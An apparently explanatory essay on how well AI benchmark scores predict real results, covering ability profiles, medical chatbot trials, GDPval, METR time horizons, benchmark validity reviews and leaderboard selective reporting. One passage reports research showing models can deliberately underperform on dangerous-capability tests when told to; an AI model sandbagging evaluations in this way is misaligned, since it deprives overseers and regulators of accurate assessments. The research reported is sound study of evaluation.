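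The way the researchers select questions adds to the overlap. A question stays in the sample for one ability if no other demand is higher, though others may be equally high. A question with level 4 for logic, quantitative reasoning and formal knowledge therefore counts towards all three curves. If a model fails it for lack of knowledge, its levels for logic and quantitative reasoning fall too. This makes large differences between a model's levels more believable than small ones.

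### Hard questions and missing abilities

ADeLe has few good questions at level 5 and above. The best models still answer many of those correctly, so the point where their success would fall to 50% lies beyond the data. To complete the curves, the researchers assume that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give this assumption half the total weight in the fit. The highest abilities in the profiles are therefore partly extrapolated, and would be more so for current models.

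An absolute scale makes this problem easier to fix than ordinary saturation. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the items now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Evaluators could then add harder questions, for example from Humanity's Last Exam, without changing the levels of the existing ones. An old model's measured ability would hardly change, because it would fail nearly all the new questions, as its curve already predicts. Evaluators would still have to write those questions and rate them reliably, and people and models may struggle to tell level 8 from level 9.

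Most items in ADeLe require no social cognition or spatial reasoning. All are text, nearly all have one correct answer, and none requires a model to act over many steps and respond to what happens. A profile therefore gives little indication of how well a model would handle an angry customer or a week of software work. The researchers acknowledge these gaps and invite others to add scales, but harder questions alone would not be enough. New scales would need new tasks as well as new rubrics, because the benchmarks ADeLe draws on mostly don't test such things. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the study's secondary authors, who admits to being "likely somewhat biased", is most hopeful about adding propensities, because they are relevant to safety.

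### Does a good prediction show that an ability exists?

The 18 ratings could predict success even if models had no separate abilities matching the scales, because GPT-4o might simply have a good sense of how hard a question is and express it through all of them. GPT-4o's single rating of overall difficulty predicts success quite well, with an AUROC of 0.70 on new benchmarks. The full set reaches 0.75, so the separate scales contain some further information, but part of that could concern the topic or format of the question. Atypicality, volume and unguessability predict success well above chance, although none of them is meant to be a cognitive ability.

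A scale should at least put harder questions at higher levels. To check this, the researchers selected, for each scale, the questions on which no other demand was higher. Models succeeded less often as the demand rose on every scale except spatial reasoning. Either there were too few suitable questions or the spatial ratings don't capture what makes such questions hard for models. A model's spatial level is hard to interpret until someone finds out which explanation is right.

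Changing one demand at a time would give better evidence. If a model's logic ability is at level 3, it should fail much more often when a question's logic demand rises from 2 to 4. A small increase in the knowledge required should make little difference if the model's knowledge level is well above it. Existing benchmarks rarely allow this comparison because their harder questions usually have several higher demands at once. Zhou and colleagues found only a few questions in ADeLe with high reasoning demands and low demands elsewhere, and they describe such questions as difficult to write.

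Comparing models trained in different ways gives good evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities in these models. The small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers have much higher reasoning levels than their knowledge levels would suggest, while very large models without such training show the opposite pattern. If ADeLe measured only general difficulty, all of a model's levels should rise and fall together. The comparison doesn't justify finer distinctions, such as the one between critical thinking and identifying relevant information.

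## How well scores predict results with real users and real work

ADeLe's profiles predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Hospitals and software companies care more about the results when a person has to describe the problem to the model, understand the reply and act on it.

A claim that a model is good at medicine can mean that it diagnoses correctly alone, that people diagnose correctly with its help, or that patients end up healthier. Exams and benchmarks measure what a model does alone, as do two newer measures built from professional tasks, OpenAI's GDPval and METR's time horizons. Measuring what people can do with a model requires an experiment in which some people work without it. Researchers also need workplace results, such as patients' recoveries or finished software, to tell whether the work improves. A score for the model alone may still predict these other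 results, and several studies have tested whether it does.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a randomized trial of medical advice from chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

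Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

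The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

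| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The last two columns show that much of the loss occurred before participants made any decision. In about three chats in ten, the model never mentioned a relevant condition, although it nearly always named one when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

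The rest of the loss came afterwards, because participants often left out relevant conditions that a model had mentioned. Even if every correct final answer came from the chat, they included such a condition only about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

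The scoring probably inflates the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances to be right than a person who lists one or two. The level-of-care results don't have this problem, because everyone picks one of five options, and there the gap is much smaller. The models alone chose the wrong level of care in over 40% of cases, so poor communication explains only some of the bad advice.

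Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. According to the University of Oxford (2026), one problem the trial uncovered was that slightly different questions could get very different answers. In this case, the difference between the questions was medically important, because only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

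### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with the accuracy of the people who used it. The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy at choosing the level of care in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy at naming conditions in all 30.

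The exam results were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so the exam was a poor forecast of where users would do best and worst. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. A uniform gap, such as every exam score being 30 points too high, would not have caused this problem.

The lack of correlation may be partly noise, because a few scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single answer moved a model's score by 17 points. The comparison is still good evidence that scores on exam questions about a condition don't show how well users will handle a case of it. But because it covers only three models, it doesn't show whether a model with much better exam scores would help people more.

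Another common substitute for human testing is to have a language model play the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o the scenarios and told it to consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, doing better than real participants on both. Their results also varied much less than those of real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care, real participants scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

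### Newer models and people with real symptoms

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best current ones. The participants were healthy people reading about invented illnesses. Someone who is really ill can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to keep asking, but may be frightened or confused. Later studies have used different models, users or cases, but none of those below repeats the Oxford design with current models.

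*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system with 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four made the model gather more information before settling on a diagnosis. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top five. The four versions that gathered more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. A fixed list of questions from medical training worked about as well as questions the model chose itself.

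This suggests that better interviewing can prevent much of the information loss seen in the Oxford study. The user-led version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an old model, so the improvement didn't depend on a newer one. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not what users concluded from it, and they had no group without AI. Only 1,228 participants reported a health professional's diagnosis to compare with the list.

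Models seem to have more trouble with missing information than with patients' everyday language. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 written cases. The models were about six percentage points better at judging urgency from patient-style messages than in an exam format. No people took part, so every message contained what its writer chose to include. Arya Rao, who led a study of diagnosis at Mass General Brigham, told Fierce Healthcare (*Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*) that models are great at naming a final diagnosis once the data is complete but struggle at the start of a case.

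Users with some training can benefit a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, both of which Oxford's participants found difficult. The cases covered a single specialty, and on one of them nobody in the control group got the diagnosis right, so there was plenty of room for help.

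*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to several leading models beat a control group on seven of eight biology benchmarks, but often scored lower than the models did alone. The score a model gets alone can therefore overstate what people achieve with it, even when it helps them.

### Two comparisons of clinical tools, two winners

Doctors also use these systems, and many choose tools made for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, over general models. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared the two types on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench tasks and 100 questions that doctors had put to the hospital's own GPT system.

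HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations for which doctors wrote marking criteria. A reply gains points for things it should include, such as advice to call an ambulance, and loses points for harmful or misleading content. A language model judges which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. For the doctors' own questions, twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the results:

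| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The exam ranked the five systems in the same order as the physicians did. HealthBench differed only in ranking GPT-5.2 above Gemini. Exams seem to predict performance much better here than in the Oxford result, but here doctors wrote the questions and judged the answers, so nobody had to get a useful answer from a conversation they didn't understand.

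MedQA scores poorly predicted how much the systems would differ on the doctors' questions. Claude beat OpenEvidence by 0.6 points on MedQA, a difference of three questions out of 500 that could easily be chance. On the doctors' questions, the gap between those two was the largest between any adjacent systems in the table. The physicians also found no significant differences in safety, so a higher average rating doesn't mean a safer answer.

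Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and showed 149 physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, again without naming the systems. They scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

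In each study, the doctors' questions came from the type of tool that won. This may be partly because doctors take different questions to a general chatbot than to a medical reference tool, and each is better at the questions it usually gets. Something else must contribute too, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence again won, by a smaller margin. When answers were graded with HealthBench's marking criteria, OpenEvidence had trailed the general models by more than 14 points.

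The judging method may explain some of this reversal. Under marking criteria, a reply earns credit for covering what the criteria's writers expected, while a specialist comparing two answers can credit anything useful. Length also mattered, as every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. The studies also used different samples of HealthBench and partly different model versions, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

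Both studies have been controversial or have obvious weaknesses. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers of the NYU study worried that general models had trained on the answers to the public benchmarks, so the team added the doctors' questions. OpenEvidence accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest, saying team members had earlier asked for access to OpenEvidence to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. In the other study, OpenEvidence emailed the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 it contacted, 1.8% responded. The lead researchers were independent of the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which, but that doesn't remove any bias in who chose to take part.

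A third study shows how little a test can predict when every system scores near the top. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems 319 questions in Chinese about medical guidelines, and every system got at least 311 right. The same systems scored from 0.29 to 0.66 out of 1 on written cases and from 0.18 to 0.45 on real laboratory reports. OpenEvidence came seventh on the written cases and first on the laboratory reports.

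Across the ten systems, the rank correlation between those two sets of cases was 0.19 (95% interval −0.51 to 0.73), which is compatible with almost no relation or a fairly strong one. The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A reply earned points for matching evidence to a patient only if it stated the relevant rule and named a source for it, which ordinary chatbots often don't do unless asked. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against treating their scores as a measure of clinical effectiveness.

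None of these comparisons measured what happened to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks there is not yet enough evidence to claim that any such system improves patients' outcomes. Trials in clinics have begun. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed patients with urgent concerns at a primary care practice while people supervised. No supervisor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but the study was not designed to show whether AMIE improved patients' outcomes.

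### GDPval

Other evaluators try to make the test resemble the job. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to supply tasks from their work, such as a legal brief, an engineering design or a nursing care plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, each taking a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be at least as good as the expert's.

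When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, just under 48%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Human graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time in the original study, so the scores depend a good deal on the graders' taste. The score also gives little indication of how bad the losing work is, because a slightly clumsy slide and an invented legal precedent can both count as one loss.

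The main criticism is that each task comes with instructions and all the necessary files. In most jobs, people have to find out what the client wants, ask colleagues for missing information and revise their work after comments. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this limit. The Oxford trial suggests that the limit matters, since its models did far better when given a complete case than when given only what a participant chose to tell them.

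A simple calculation shows what else one would need to know to get from a GDPval score to a saving of time. Suppose a worker first tries the model, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Ignoring the model's own running time, the expected time is

T = c + (1 − w) · h

where c is the time spent checking, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough and h is the time the task takes by hand. With a seven-hour task, one hour of checking and w at 50%, T is 4.5 hours, a saving of 2.5. If checking takes four hours, T is 7.5 hours and the worker would have been better off without the model. GDPval gives a rough idea of w, but c depends on the worker and on how well the model's mistakes are hidden. The formula also assumes that the worker catches every bad result.

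### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours. They then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · log₂(H / t)))

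P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and s is the slope. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The method resembles an ADeLe profile with a single scale that measures difficulty by human working time.

If the horizon H is one hour and s is 0.6, the model succeeds at about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can be trusted with an hour's work. It also doesn't mean the model works for an hour, since it may finish in minutes.

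Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved most of the tasks and few were long enough to show where it would fail.

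Critics question what METR's task times represent, because the people it timed were usually new to the code. In one comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the programmers who maintained the software, so a one-hour task on METR's scale may take an employee who knows the code only a few minutes. A computer also marks most of the solutions. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects, its solutions passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of those that METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood, because they lacked things such as documentation and adequate tests of their own.

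### From coding scores to developers' output

Judging by coding benchmarks, AI tools should already have been helping developers a lot in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for which proposed fixes are graded by running tests. The previous version had solved 49% a few months earlier. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. They randomly allowed or forbade the tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

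A small group of developers took 19% longer to do their work with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Users' impressions are therefore no substitute for measuring the work. The result applies to developers who already knew the code so well that they had little to gain from a model's general knowledge.

Other developers gained even from earlier tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who received an AI tool that suggests code as they type completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The number of completed tasks measures output, but not whether the extra software was useful to customers.

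METR repeated its experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR considers both figures unreliable because many developers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Leaving out those people and tasks probably makes the time savings look smaller than they are.

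## What reviews of benchmarks found, and the reforms proposed

How well a test score predicts anything depends partly on how carefully the test was designed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks for language models to see how their builders turned an idea such as "reasoning" into a set of questions and a score.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers, and used GPT-4o mini to remove those that were off topic. People read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that presented a new benchmark or a substantial change to an old one. For each paper, one of 29 specialists recorded how the benchmark's builders defined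 what they were measuring, where the items came from, how they marked answers and what evidence of validity they offered.

| What the builders did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Reused items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Took items from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Used convenience sampling, at least in part | 39.3% |
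| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The builders aren't always at fault for a contested definition, since some concepts, such as "harmlessness", have no settled meaning.

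The paper has no separate figure for human exams. In one place it describes the 38.2% as reuse of "previous benchmarks or human exams", which can't be right if 42.6% reused benchmarks alone.

Convenience sampling means using whatever items are easy to get. It was the only sampling method for 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model tested only on AIME questions may do worse on problems with larger numbers.

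These percentages are rough, because when two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and covers practice only up to 2024. Still, nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, and errors in coding are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical reporting.

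### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. They recommend that benchmark builders define what they want to measure, say what the definition leaves out, and test its parts separately. Builders should also keep other skills from affecting the score. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so their builders should test formatting separately or allow another try.

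The third recommendation is to choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks, for instance by random sampling, and to include reworded versions. Builders who reuse an older dataset should explain its limits and compare results on the old and new versions. All builders should prepare for contamination by checking for leaks and holding back some items. They should also report how many items they used and how uncertain the scores are.

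The seventh recommendation is error analysis, or finding out why models fail. High scores can need explaining too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them.

Finally, builders should justify each decision that leads from the concept to the task, the items and the claims about the results. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every point. They suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each omission.

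### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 items correctly, for a score of 80%. If the items are a random sample of the questions we care about, an approximate 95% interval for its success rate on all such questions is

s ± 1.96 · √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n is the number of items. The square root comes to 0.028, so the interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

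A second model gets 168 of the same 200 items right and scores 84%. Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them item by item, which is more precise than comparing two separate intervals. If the second model got 16 items right that the first got wrong, and the first got 8 right that the second got wrong, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −1 to 9 points, so the two models could be equally good. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. If two models near 80% answered separate samples of questions, each would need about 12,000 items to bring the margin of error on the difference down to one point.

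*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the items in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on all similar questions. The interval of 74% to 86% is for generalized accuracy. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it reflects only variation between runs. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

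Repeated runs also show how consistently models answer each question, which an average score leaves out. The models NIST tested scored about 83% both on reading simple tables and on spotting invalid arguments, but they were more consistent from run to run on individual table questions than on individual arguments. Users therefore have more reason to repeat a question about an argument than one about a table.

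None of this corrects for convenience sampling. If a benchmark's builder picked 200 unusually easy questions, the formula gives a precise-looking interval around a score that is too high.

### Rewards for a high score

Better statistics also don't help if developers report only their best results. Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark problems from 2014 to 2024. They started from well-cited critical papers and followed the citations, so their review is good evidence of which problems researchers have documented but not of how common each one is.

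Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, and researchers need them to get published, so neither has much reason to look for flaws in a test they do well on. Outsiders often can't check the results. In one study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four of 24 leading benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. Without such checks, it is easy to try several prompts or settings and report only the best score. A developer might also want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, to avoid regulation. Researchers have shown that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus can do badly on such tests when told to, while keeping their scores on general tests.

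Similarly, old tests stay in use partly because reviewers of scientific papers expect results on familiar benchmarks, which makes it hard for new ones to catch on. In 2024, developers were still comparing chatbots on HellaSwag, a 2019 benchmark in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told The Markup (*Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, 2024) that models in 2019 could answer questions like when George Washington was born.

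One well-documented case of selective reporting comes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena or LMArena. Visitors to its website enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Arena converts the votes into a score for each model. Arena let developers test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4.

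A version of Llama 4 Maverick came second on the leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. The public model gave shorter answers, without the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to find out how much a developer could gain from luck alone. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the difference is unsurprising, but a developer who can withdraw one entry keeps the higher score. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level. Real versions also differ in quality, which increases the advantage.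 For example, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Meta's private scores are unknown, so nobody can say how much its result gained. Many of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. New votes do remove bias that comes from luck, provided they outweigh the old ones, but they don't remove the advantage of a version that a developer chose because voters like its style. The Decoder reports that Arena considers it good if testing helps developers meet people's preferences. It may be, but the score is then weaker evidence of anything else, such as accuracy.

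### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who gave models equal practice before a test, accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks but thinks they don't explain how machine learning advanced so quickly, mainly through competition on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but developers put it online and spent years adjusting their programs to score higher on it, which should have made the scores useless.

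Hardt's explanation is that rankings hold up much better than scores. He gives it in his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and in an essay of the same name from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The evidence comes mostly from programs that sort photographs into categories. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agrees with their ranking on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, however, changed even between similar datasets.

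A researcher choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better. Thousands of such correct choices can add up to great progress, even if every published percentage is a poor guide to the program's accuracy elsewhere. This explanation fits ImageNet well, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs to know the actual error rate.

It also fits language models less well, according to Hardt. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same data, but competing language models don't, so a worse model can rank higher because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes giving all models equal practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this proposal with a method that needs no separate practice data. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, but the rankings became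 much more alike after equal preparation.

Leaderboards for language models often combine many tests, which can let a weak model change the order of the strong ones. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on five tests. Model A beats model B on three and loses on two, so A leads with an average place of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then a weak model joins. It comes last on the three tests that A wins, but second, ahead of A, on the two that B wins. A's average place becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt says that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order of the top contenders in this way, and that the problem gets worse as the tests become more varied.

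Finally, models are becoming so good that people can't easily mark their answers. Evaluators can use other models as judges and correct their biases with a sample of human marks. But Hardt says that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

Rankings of language models are not arbitrary, though. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks using only items that worked similarly across model families. Their correlations imply that the new and old rankings put roughly 95% to 97% of model pairs in the same order. The changes matter most for models with close scores, and Zheng and Yang call for extra evidence before interpreting a gap of less than one point. They changed only the items used within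 each benchmark, which is an easier test than switching to a different benchmark.

### Two scores put through the checklist

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, which many people treat as a test of reasoning. The same steps can apply to GPT-4's bar exam result.

| Step | GPT-4's bar exam score, 2023 | GSM8K as a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-4 is as good at law as the top 10% of candidates | A model that solves these problems can reason |
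| Construct | Legal competence, only part of which the exam covers | Multi-step mathematical reasoning, mixed with reading and arithmetic |
| Item sample | Questions chosen to test human candidates | New problems written from varied prompts and checked by people |
| Uncertainty | About 6 points either way on 200 multiple-choice questions, plus 9 points between prompts | About 1 point either way for a score of 95% on 1,319 problems |
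| Error analysis | Should separate unknown rules from misapplied ones | Absent at first, but later researchers classified the errors |
| Outside evidence | Would require results from legal work | New problems of the same kind, and other tests of reasoning |

The bar exam score fails mainly at the first two steps. The narrower claim that GPT-4 could answer about three in four official multiple-choice questions is well supported, but even a more precise score wouldn't be evidence of legal competence. Eriksson and colleagues also list professional exams among the poor substitutes for real skill, but rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and add no new measurements.

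Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K more favorably. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, and object only when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. They suggest rating how much reading and how much reasoning each problem requires. They would also let models answer with a mathematical expression for a computer to evaluate, so that arithmetic errors aren't mistaken for reasoning errors. They think contamination has probably raised scores over time, citing lower scores on newly written problems. This explanation fits the weaker models better, since the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

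### What the reforms cost, and how well they work

Some reforms change how evaluators use existing questions. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) gives more weight to questions that help predict which models people prefer. The researchers learned the weights from small and medium-sized models, and the reweighted benchmark accurately ranked much larger models for helpfulness and honesty. As few as 1,500 questions, about 7% of the original set, were enough. But a benchmark adjusted to match human preferences can no longer serve as an independent check on them.

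| Reform | Main cost | Who must act | Evidence that it improves measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and tests of differences | Almost none | Anyone who publishes scores | Strong, from statistical theory and NIST's analysis of 22 models |
| Repeated runs | Computing | Evaluators | Strong for precision |
| Clear definitions and stated limits | Researchers' time | Benchmark builders | Mostly argument |
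| Representative new items | Specialists' time | Benchmark builders | Strong in theory, if builders can list the range of tasks |
| Error analysis | Specialists' time | Builders and evaluators | Individual cases, such as the X-ray program |
| Equal practice before the test | Extra training for every model | Researchers with access to the models | Rankings on related tests agree better |
| Weights based on preferences | Human comparisons | Leaderboard operators | Better prediction of preferences for new models |
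| Publishing every version's score | Little money, but developers lose an advantage | Leaderboard operators | The experiment with identical entries shows the bias it would remove |

Reporting intervals around scores takes the least effort of the proposed reforms and is among the best supported, so there is little excuse for omitting them. But intervals account only for chance variation in scores. Definitions and sampling affect whether a test measures the right thing, and the evidence for reforming them is weaker. Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow their checklist predict real results better than others do. Private tests, ability profiles and trials with users address some of the same faults but require more resources.

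### Adoption in 2026

Standards bodies have taken up many of the recommendations, mostly as voluntary guidance. *Best Practice* (2026) was issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Several of its steps for defining and justifying a measurement match Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. It also tells evaluators to report uncertainty, work out how many items they need and compare automated marking with human judgement. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or build a test, so it can't do much about poor sampling by test builders.

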